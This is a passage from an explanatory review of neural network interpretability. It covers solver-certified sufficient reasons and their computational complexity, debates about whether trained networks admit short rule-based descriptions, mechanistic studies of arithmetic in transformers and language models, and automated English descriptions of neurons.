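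Testing all inputs separately and freeing every one that passes would be faster, but it can give a wrong answer. Freeing only *b* leaves a total of at least 4, and freeing only *d* leaves at least 5, so each seems dispensable, but freeing both allows a total of 3. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) therefore frees several inputs together only after calculating a limit on their combined effect.

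The lowest total for this unit is easy to find because it occurs when every free input is 0. In a network with several layers, one input may raise some neurons and lower others, so the check requires a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints. The constraints are the network's equations, the values of the fixed inputs and the condition that the decision is different. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the input can stay free. Ignatiev (2020) points out in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* that some solvers also produce a record of the proof, which others can check independently.

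Calculating ranges is often quicker than a full search. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that receives (0, 1, 1) and outputs 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. They let the first input take any value from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron computes 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *x*₃, so its activation lies between 3 and 5. Carrying the ranges through the network gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. Class 2 therefore always scores higher, so the second and third inputs are a sufficient reason for the prediction.

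If the ranges had overlapped, the test would have been inconclusive, because a range can include values that the network never produces. Methods based on ranges may therefore keep inputs fixed unnecessarily, but any reason they certify is sufficient.

Bassan and colleagues use ranges to save time. They merge neurons that behave alike until only 10% remain, and widen the ranges to allow for the error. If an input passes the check on this reduced network, it would also pass on the original. If it fails, they run the apparent counterexample through the original network. If it is a counterexample there too, the input must stay fixed. Otherwise they restore some neurons and try again.

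### What the complexity results imply

For an explanation of *n* inputs, the algorithm needs about *n* checks, so the difficulty depends on how hard each check is. Barceló and colleagues classified this problem and two related ones for inputs that are 0 or 1:

| Question | Single unit | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
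| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* inputs? | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many settings of the free inputs give "yes"? | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Finding a smallest reason for a single unit's decision takes little work. In the example, *a* supports "yes" by 3, *b* by 2, *d* by 1 and *c* by −2. Adding inputs to the reason in that order until the decision is certain gives a smallest reason.

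A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. One counterexample shows that a set of inputs is not a sufficient reason, but there may be no comparably short proof that a set is sufficient. A complete problem is as hard as any in its class. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can quickly check sufficient reasons for every multilayer network.

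Finding a smallest reason is harder still, because it requires searching through possible sets and checking each one. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes Σ₂ᵖ as the problems that would be in NP if coNP problems took a single step. The search would therefore be hard even if each check were instant, which is a good reason to settle for subset-minimal explanations.

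Most researchers believe that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are even harder. Replacing certainty with an exact probability therefore does not make the problem easier. Barceló and colleagues show that good approximations are feasible for a single unit but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer networks in general.

These problems are hard because a network can implement any logical circuit. A neuron that computes max(0, 1 − *x*) acts as NOT, and one that computes max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) acts as AND. Someone could therefore build a difficult logical puzzle into a network, and explaining the network's output would require solving the puzzle. These results all concern the worst case, so a trained network may be much easier to explain.

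Computational difficulty is also different from difficulty for a reader. Finding a smallest reason is NP-complete for decision trees, even though people commonly regard them as easy to interpret. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

A more ambitious explanation would name a set of inputs that always determines the decision, whatever values those inputs take. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that checking whether a set does this is coNP-hard, even for a single unit. The explanation may also be useless, as in the four-input example, where only the full set {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} qualifies.

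### How large a network solvers can handle

In 2020, Ignatiev wrote that this approach could analyse neural networks "of modest size". This is still a fair description, although the networks have grown. The table lists some of the larger tests from 2025 and 2026. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of objects, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs. The tests used different computers and guarantees of different strength, so their times are only roughly comparable.

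| Source | Network | Time for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues | MNIST: 7 hidden layers of 200 neurons | 122 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues | CIFAR-10: 2 convolutional layers, then layers of 128 and 64 neurons | 20 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues | GTSRB: 2 convolutional layers, then a layer of 128 neurons | 2.8 hours |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | GTSRB: 2 small convolutional layers, then a layer of 20 neurons | 138 seconds |

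Without merging neurons, Bassan and colleagues needed 208 seconds, 31 minutes and 6.5 hours for their three networks.

In all these tests, the guarantee covers only small changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, Bassan and colleagues let each free pixel change by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10. Free pixels are therefore more restricted than *c* in the example, which could take any value.

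Proving that an explanation is minimal can take much longer than finding it. For their traffic-sign network, Boumazouza and colleagues found a sufficient reason of about 322 inputs in 7 seconds by calculating ranges. A full solver then took over two minutes more to confirm that none of those inputs could be removed.

Exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers. Ranges alone freed about 476 of the 1,024 pixels, so the explanation still contained more than half the image, and nobody knows how many of the remaining pixels are necessary.

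Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the solver's work in another way. A solver normally has to consider two cases for each neuron, active or outputting zero, so 50 neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations. Running the network once on the input shows which case applies to each neuron. Kolárik and colleagues either have the solver try those cases first, or fix the cases and add the conditions for them to the explanation.

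Their illustration is a network with three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons:

- *h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁ + *x*₃)
- *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃)

The network chooses class 1 if *h*₁ is at least 4*h*₂. On the input (1, 1, 3), *h*₁ is 5 and *h*₂ is 0, so the network chooses class 1. The first neuron is active when 2*x*₁ + *x*₃ > 0, and the second is zero when *x*₂ ≤ *x*₁ + *x*₃. Whenever both conditions hold, the network must choose class 1.

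This explanation covers inputs such as (2, 2, 1), where all three values have changed. A sufficient reason could not cover such inputs, because it has to hold some values fixed. The formula also relates the input values to each other, which matters for medical data, where a risk may depend on two measurements together.

Kolárik and colleagues tested networks with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons and up to 3,072 inputs, with a limit of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. An earlier method that did not help the solver in this way never finished on networks with more than four layers. Fixing every neuron worked best on traffic signs and medical data, but ran into the time limit on deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. A compromise usually ranked first or second. It left unfixed any neuron that switched between active and inactive when a slight change to the image altered the decision. With 200 neurons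 per layer, more of the methods timed out.

The formulas are far too long to read. They can take up hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX, an earlier tool that lists inputs. People need other software to turn them into something useful, such as a picture of how far each pixel can darken without changing the decision. The fastest setting produced formulas that were correct but explained almost nothing, because they usually covered only the original input.

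Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that the solvers they rely on are still limited for state-of-the-art networks. Better solvers would help, but even a complete proof may give the reader a list of several hundred pixels.

### Proof without recognisable concepts

A person explains a traffic sign by mentioning an arrow or a red border, but neither is an input to the network. A sufficient reason can only list inputs, which are pixels for an image or tokens for text, and the list may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. The guarantee then doesn't cover the features a person would use in an explanation.

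The length of the list is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how much the free pixels may change. When Bassan and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.012 on MNIST, the average reason had 219 pixels, compared with only 59 for changes of up to 0.007. The shorter explanations look better, but their guarantee covers only smaller changes. If no change within the limit can alter the decision, the sufficient reason is the empty set. Boumazouza and colleagues say that there is then no valid explanation, though the network presumably still relied on something in the image.

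Some results count against the objection. On traffic signs, 93% of the pixels in Bassan and colleagues' explanations lay within the area that people had marked as the sign. The figure was 60% for Anchors, a popular method that tests candidate explanations on random variations of the input. In one image, the edges of an arrow were enough without its interior. But the explanation gives only pixel positions, so someone has to look at the image and supply the word "arrow", just as someone had to supply "vertical rails" for the formula about cradles and fire escapes.

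The objection is weaker when the inputs are already meaningful. Ignatiev discusses a model that classifies animals from facts such as whether they have feathers. The model is a set of small decision trees rather than a neural network, but the definition of a sufficient reason is the same. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad also lacks all four, yet the model classifies it as an amphibian. A solver produced a reason with no exceptions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail.

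Anyone can read that list, but it is ambiguous in the same way as {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *d*}. The model's published scores imply that replacing "tail" with "venomous" would give another minimal reason.

The toad example illustrates the defenders' main reply, that an explanation in familiar terms may be false and logic can find a counterexample. Ignatiev reports a test of Anchors and two other popular methods, LIME and SHAP, on models trained on five datasets, including income and criminal reoffending. Over 99% of the explanations from Anchors had counterexamples on two of the datasets, but only 3% did on a third. The figures ranged from 24% to 94% for LIME and from 17% to 86% for SHAP.

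This standard is severe because a single exception makes an explanation incorrect, even if that combination of inputs would never occur. Ignatiev accepts that the results assume explanations should hold for all possible inputs. Anchors explanations are only meant to hold in most cases, so it is fairer to check how often they do. For explanations that Anchors rated as about 99% reliable, a program that estimates the number of exceptions gave an average estimated reliability of 67%, 75% and 87% on three datasets. When the test included only inputs similar to the original, the averages were 81%, 80% and 92%. The program's theoretical margin of error is large, but in practice such estimates have been much more accurate than the theory guarantees.

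Bassan and colleagues also found that few explanations from Anchors were sufficient, even though the free pixels could change only slightly. The sufficient share was 25% on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on GTSRB. Anchors took about a second or less per image.

The defenders are right that a plausible explanation needs checking, but a list of pixels is still hard to understand. Their evidence supports using logic to test explanations more than using it to write them. A person or a fast method could propose a short explanation, and a solver could look for an exception. That takes one check instead of hundreds, and an exception such as the toad is easy to understand. Ignatiev describes such a procedure, which repairs explanations that fail and tries to shorten those that pass.

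However, a solver can test an explanation in this way only if the explanation refers to the network's inputs. It cannot check "because there is an arrow" until someone specifies which pixel patterns count as an arrow. One alternative is to use features from a middle layer as the inputs, since the remaining layers form a network of their own. A solver could then prove that certain features were enough for the decision, but not that the feature people had named "arrow" responds to arrows.

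## Are trained networks too complex for rules?

A solver can prove that several hundred pixels settle a decision, but few people would call that list an explanation. Some researchers expect every rule-based account of a capable network to end this way, whatever method produces it. Their reasoning runs as follows:

- Networks succeed at tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, for which nobody has managed to write adequate rules.
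- What they learn therefore has no short description.
- People can understand a set of rules only if it is short.
- So rules cannot explain what the networks have learned.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that trained networks may be too complex to describe with a small set of rules. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what those lines do. Training then sets millions of weights, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They compare tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough never to lose despite 255,168 possible games, with Go, which needs so many rules that nobody knows the number. A Go player who has learned any small set of those rules still has a lot to gain from the rest.

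Lillicrap and Kording trace the difficulty to the world that networks learn from. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song is about red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a network that learns them has to store them one by one. Lillicrap and Kording also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Existing methods could not easily reduce these networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken networks were unreadable.

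In the better-known essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) similarly calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them, but his advice is about what to build into a system. His evidence is that in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, programs that relied on search and learning overtook programs built around human knowledge. This supports the claim that people are bad at writing the rules in advance, but leaves open whether they could recognise the rules in a network that had already found them.

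Later discussion of the essay has mostly been about what to build. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems search and learning can and cannot solve. Sutton's later "big world hypothesis", which he discusses on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, holds that the world is far more complex than any agent. If so, a network can contain only an approximation of the world, and the world's endless detail does not show how much detail the network contains.

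Lillicrap and Kording accept that an "intermediate language" may exist that would describe trained networks compactly. Their standard for it is strict, since programmers should be able to use it to write a working image recogniser without training. An explanation can be useful long before it meets that standard. The weakest step in the argument is therefore the inference from "nobody could write the rules" to "no short description exists", which researchers have tested on several kinds of network.

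### Turning a whole network into a decision tree

Researchers were extracting rules from whole networks long before today's language models. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented a program called TREPAN. It produces a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that ends in an answer, and tries to make the tree give the same answers as the network.

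TREPAN gives the network examples and records its answers, without using its weights. Ordinary tree-building programs have few training examples left deep in the tree, but TREPAN can generate new ones that fit the answers to all the tree's earlier questions on that branch. It uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. To decide which branch to extend next, it multiplies the share of examples that reach a branch by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. A branch with 30% of the examples and 10% disagreement scores 0.03, so it is extended before one with 5% of the examples and 40% disagreement, which scores 0.02.

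Each question in the tree can take the form "do at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold?", which keeps the tree short. Writing "at least 5 of these 10" with only AND and OR takes 252 combinations of five conditions. Craven and Shavlik had found that earlier methods, which produced only AND rules, typically gave rule sets far too complex to understand. The length of a description therefore depends partly on the language used to write it.

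They limited each tree to 15 questions and measured fidelity, the share of test examples on which the tree and the network gave the same answer:

| Task | Input features | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 57 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
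| Votes in Congress | 15 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

For heart disease and voting, a dozen questions captured most of what the network did. The promoter result is weaker than it looks because the tree agreed with the correct answer more often (87.6%) than with the network (85.7%), so it described the task slightly better than it described the network. On protein-coding DNA, the two figures differ by only a percentage point.

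These networks had at most one hidden layer, with no more than 40 neurons, and their inputs were facts or DNA letters that a specialist could read. Craven and Shavlik accept that in some domains a high-fidelity tree may have to be very large. Later versions of this approach covered groups of networks and networks that predict quantities, but images remained a problem. Lillicrap and Kording cite Frosst and Hinton's 2017 attempt to turn a handwritten-digit network into a decision tree as a sign that even such simple networks are hard to put into a readable form. Decision-tree questions about single pixels are hard to follow for the same reason that lists of pixels are.

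A tree of this kind also explains only the network's answers, so two networks that always agree would get the same tree even if they worked in entirely different ways. Finding out whether the computation itself has a short description requires looking inside the network.

### A short algorithm in a small network

Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock, where 8 o'clock plus 6 hours is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers on a "clock" with 113 positions. The network has about 225,000 weights, judging by the dimensions they give, but they found an algorithm in it that fits in a few lines.

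The network treats each number as an angle. At frequency *k*, the number *n* becomes the angle *w*ₖ*n*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113, and the network stores its sine and cosine. It then goes through three steps:

1. It combines the two inputs with the school identity cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*), and the matching one for the sine.
2. It gives every possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.
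3. It adds up the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A single frequency would be unreliable. For example, 50 + 70 = 120, which wraps round to 7. At frequency 14, the cosine is 1 for the correct answer and 0.998 for the wrong answer 15, so a small error could reverse their order. At frequency 35, however, the cosine for 15 is −0.99. Only the correct answer has a high cosine at all five frequencies.

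Nanda and colleagues tested the account by substituting it for parts of the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the prediction error by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the error, while deleting everything else reduced the error by 70%. If the short description had left out something the network needed, deleting everything else should have increased the error.

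The training run also shows that the number of weights in a network can't determine how long a description of it has to be. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the possible sums. It first memorised them and failed on the rest. Much later it began to answer nearly all the others correctly, a delayed change known as grokking. The number of weights was the same throughout. Training also penalised large weights, and the change did not occur without some pressure of this kind. The review *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that measures of a network's internal complexity typically fall when grokking occurs.

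*Assign and Add* (2026) describes the same kind of mechanism in a small model that first has to look up the values of variables, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes it in an image generator that does sums on pictures of numbers. But not every network uses this mechanism, so knowing the task is not enough to know the explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues found networks that use a different algorithm, called "pizza", or run several algorithms in parallel. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that, for ordinary addition of long numbers, Quirke and Barez found separate streams for the digits, with different algorithms for different positions.

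The algorithm also does not determine the weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out that many different circuits can implement the same algorithm. An explanation is useful because it leaves out such detail, but rebuilding this exact network would require far more information.

A weakness of modular addition as a reply to Lillicrap and Kording is that anybody can write a rule for it, so it is more like tic-tac-toe than Go. The example does not show that a network trained on pictures of cats or on conversation has a short description. Nanda and colleagues also caution that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a single simple task.

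### Arithmetic in language models

Language models also learn arithmetic, but they learn it from general text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for an algorithm in four such models, including Llama3-8B, which has eight billion weights. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm.

One example is 226 − 68. A neuron in a late layer is highly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number or a result that leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. No single neuron picks out 158, but several together could. Suppose, for illustration, that a second neuron responded to results ending in 8. Together with the first, it would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a third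 neuron for results below 165 would leave only 158.

For each of the four arithmetic operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for accurate answers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to at least one type of heuristic. The matching was loose, because a neuron's pattern only had to overlap with the heuristic's by more than 60%. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems that type should affect by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. When the model got a problem wrong, more heuristics applied on average than when it was right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

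Addition has a short rule, but the model appears to have learned thousands of partial ones. Each entry in the list is a precise rule about ranges or remainders. This evidence therefore supports the argument from complexity as a case against a short rule-based explanation, but not as a case against using rules to describe the parts. Much the same is true of Friedman and colleagues' long lists of rules for attention features.

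*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a more orderly method in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two of the same models, and in Llama3.1-8B. The models represent a number from 0 to 99 by its size and by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Nine functions describe the resulting helix-like shape. To compute *a* + *b*, the models combine the positions of *a* and *b* into the position of the sum, much as Nanda and colleagues' network does.

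To check this, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a sum, replaced its first number with another, and then restored the model's activation for the original number. Restoring the full activation raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Restoring only the part the helix captures raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general statistical summary of up to the same size. So for addition, the helix's nine functions capture most of the activation's effect on the score. For multiplying by 1.5, however, the full activation raised the score by 7.86, the helix by 5.16 and the summary by 6.65. The helix also did worse than the summary on whole-number division and on a simple equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the models may use additional structure for such tasks.

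In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues connected the circles to individual neurons. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than working on a circle of twelve months. When they inserted the relevant part of its activation into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to output 14 (or, oddly, 114). For many of the month questions the model got wrong, the same test still produced the correct sum, so the error came in the conversion.

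In one layer, 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer's total, perform most of that layer's computation of the sum. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of this type in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and the neurons in each group jointly indicate the sum's position in that cycle. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off those two shifted the model towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

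Nikankin and colleagues could list a neuron for odd sums as one more heuristic, but Feucht and colleagues treat it as part of one of several circles that together make up an addition procedure. Some of the apparent disorder therefore comes from describing neurons one at a time. It is unclear how much, because Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations and many layers, and they regard periodic features as only part of a larger mechanism. Feucht and colleagues explain one step in one model, and do not know how the model converts 14 to February.

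The heuristics also depend less on particular wording than memorised tricks might. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared symbolic sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama-3 models and found a compact set of neurons that served all three formats. When a model solved a sum in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected over 97% of the errors. The copied activations may already have contained the answer, so the result is better evidence that the formats share a route to the output than that they share every earlier step.

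Researchers have shortened their descriptions of arithmetic by finding better variables, but they haven't done the same for facts about balloons. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strongest for that kind of knowledge, because its content is a long list and any full description of it will also be long.

### Counting bits

A limit on length applies to explanations in every language, as a rough count shows. That includes ordinary language, which some people who find this argument convincing think is needed to explain networks.

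A bit is the answer to one yes/no question. Choosing freely among 50,000 words takes about 15.6 bits per word, so a 200-word paragraph can carry at most about 3,100 bits. Real English is partly predictable, so it carries less, roughly 5 bits per word or 1,000 bits for the paragraph. Llama3-8B has eight billion weights of 16 bits each, for a total of 128 billion bits, or about 128 million times as much as the paragraph.

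Much of the information in the weights may be redundant, but even if only one bit in a thousand mattered, a full description would need 128,000 paragraphs. Even a shrunken ImageNet network has 100,000 numbers, which at 16 bits each come to 1.6 million bits, or 320,000 words of English.

Formulas are no more limited than English in how much information they can carry. Mu and Andreas built formulas from 1,105 concepts and three ways of joining them, so a formula of ten concepts carries about 115 bits, as much as 23 words of English. In any language, a text of 1,000 bits can single out one of at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, while the weights of Llama3-8B have 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings. Almost all of those settings have no short description in English or in logic. Training does not pick settings at random, which is why the network trained on modular addition could have a short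 description. Once the reader knows the general method, naming the five frequencies takes only 22 bits.

A network that is too complex for a page of rules is also too complex for a page of prose. A paragraph can reasonably give only the main points, but so can a short formula with exceptions.

### Words that point to what the reader knows

A better defence of English is that the count leaves out what the reader already knows. The word "sarcasm" takes at most about 16 bits to send, and no short formula defines it in terms of letters or activations. But a reader who knows the word can apply it to sentences they have never seen, because it points to a large store of knowledge that writer and reader share.

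This store of knowledge may be large. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people hold more than a megabyte of information about their language, and suggest that people recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and may know megabytes about each. The short word "balloon" gives the reader access to what they know about the rubber, the clowns and the song. Lillicrap and Kording used balloons to show that such knowledge can't be compressed, but a writer doesn't have to compress it if the reader already has it.

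This answers the bit-count objection only where the network's concept matches the reader's. A reader will interpret the word "sarcasm" using their own concept of it, and the network may have learned a slightly different one. Suppose a feature agrees with a reader's judgement on 95% of a million sentences, and the exceptions follow no pattern. The word takes very few bits and lets the reader predict the feature correctly on that 95%, but it doesn't identify the exceptions. Listing them would take about 286,000 bits, or nearly 300 paragraphs.

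Formulas can use the same pointers. "Sarcastic AND NOT inside a quotation" relies on the reader's grasp of sarcasm as an English sentence would, much as Mu and Andreas's formulas relied on human labels. English is still more practical because every word is available without preparation, and a writer can describe a concept that has no name, such as the tone people use when they pretend to agree. A formula can be just as short once somebody has added that concept to its vocabulary.

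Mathematical terms, like everyday words, can point to ideas readers already have. The account of modular addition is short because readers know what a cosine is and agree on every case, as they do with even numbers. Everyday English has no word for a quantity that repeats every five numbers, or for the shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, so a plain-language explanation of those networks would have to define these ideas from scratch or borrow the mathematical terms. Mathematics, in turn, has no word for what a sarcasm feature responds to.

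## Free-form English descriptions of neurons and features

Everyday words can describe patterns that no formula defines, but someone has to choose the words for each neuron or feature. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) counts 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features. People cannot describe that many units by hand, so researchers have other neural networks write the descriptions. Most methods collect the inputs on which a unit is most active and look for a phrase that fits them. The methods differ in how they choose the phrase and how they test it.

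### Finding a specific phrase for a vision neuron

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) presented MILAN, a method for describing neurons in image networks. For each neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most and marks the regions where its activation is within its top 1%.

People tend to describe such regions accurately but too generally. The human description of one neuron was simply "text", although the neuron responds specifically to text on screens. MILAN therefore looks for the description *d* that has the highest pointwise mutual information with the set of regions *E*:

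PMI(*d*; *E*) = log *p*(*d* | *E*) − log *p*(*d*)

Here *p*(*d* | *E*) is the probability that a person would use the description for these regions, and *p*(*d*) is the probability that a person would use it for any neuron at all. A generic phrase fits many neurons, so its *p*(*d*) is high and it loses most of its advantage. The probabilities below are invented:

| Description | Probability for these regions | Probability for any neuron | PMI | PMI with a weaker penalty |
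|---|---|---|---|---|
| text | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| text on screens | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 4.61 | −1.48 |

An ordinary captioning program would choose "text" because people are twice as likely to use it for these regions as "text on screens". Mutual information favours the longer phrase because people hardly ever use it for other neurons.

The full penalty also discourages common words such as "the", which makes the descriptions ungrammatical. MILAN multiplies log *p*(*d*) by 0.2 to avoid this, as in the last column. With the weaker penalty, a phrase that is 100 times rarer overall than another scores higher only if it is at most 2.5 times less likely for the regions in question.

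Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so two small networks estimate them. Hernandez and colleagues trained both on 60,000 human descriptions, three for each of about 20,000 neurons. The captioning network proposes 50 phrases for a new neuron, and MILAN picks the one with the best weighted score.

Because MILAN describes neurons in English, it can capture patterns that the formulas of Mu and Andreas could not. For example, one neuron is active on grass near animals, but not on grass alone. A formula that combines concepts pixel by pixel cannot express "near", because no pixel shows both the grass and the animal.

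Hernandez and colleagues compared the descriptions with human descriptions of neurons in a network that MILAN had not seen in training. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. For an AlexNet trained on everyday objects, MILAN scored 0.38, captioning alone 0.34, Network Dissection 0.24 and Mu and Andreas's formulas 0.01. The formulas' score probably exaggerates the difference, since a string of ANDs and ORs would hardly resemble a human phrase even if it were correct. For a ResNet trained on scenes, MILAN's advantage over captioning alone was only 0.01. MILAN also made errors. For example, it described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it left out cupcakes when describing a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes.

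Some descriptions were still useful. Hernandez and colleagues used them to find neurons that respond to text in images. Deleting those neurons made a classifier more reliable on images with misleading text.

### Activity outside the top images

Agreement with human descriptions is limited evidence, because the people saw the same 15 most strongly activating images as MILAN. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron in a ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and prediction error on each of 50,000 images. The 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for 0.26% of its total effect on average. The top tenth of the images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

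Strong activations matter more than weak ones. If every image had mattered equally, 15 of them would have accounted for only 0.03% of the effect. But descriptions based on strong activations, like formulas for top activations, miss what a neuron responds to when it is less active. For example, neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing when it is highly active, and to dog-like animals at lower activations.

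Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test a description on new images instead. An image generator draws pictures from the description, and the test compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. The score is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a photograph does, so a useless description scores about 0.5. To check the score, they applied it to output neurons, whose correct labels they knew. In a ResNet18, the correct labels averaged 0.98 and random ones 0.47. Existing description methods varied greatly in quality, and descriptions of early layers were generally less accurate than those of later layers. The test can expose a description that is too broad, but it cannot reveal that neuron 136 responds to dogs, because a generator prompted for snow will not draw them.

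### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied the idea to text on a much larger scale. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and then again to test the descriptions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. GPT-4 receives five excerpts of 64 tokens on which the neuron is highly active, along with the activations, and writes a short description.
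2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token as a whole number from 0 to 10. This step is called simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the actual activations *a*.

With bars for averages, the correlation is:

score = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) ÷ √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²)

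The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose a neuron has the description "days of the week" and the test text is "on Monday not Tuesday". If the activations on the four words are 0, 4, 0 and 0, and the predictions are 0, 8, 0 and 8, the score is 0.58. If the text were only "on Monday", the score would be 1, even though the description would be just as wrong about Tuesday.

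Most of the descriptions scored poorly, and *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives an average score of 0.15. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, counted over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI said most of these neurons were not very interesting.

Scores fell in later layers, the reverse of what Kopf and colleagues found for images. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that scores also fell steeply when the researchers described neurons in larger models. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain today's far larger models one neuron at a time.

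A correlation also does not show that the neuron matters to the model's output. Bills and colleagues used a second test that replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the output changed. A score of 1 means the output stayed the same, and 0 means the predictions did no better than always using the neuron's average activation. This test takes a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they considered a reasonable substitute. Even a perfect score on either test would not establish the neuron's purpose. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences.

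### The audit of the best descriptions

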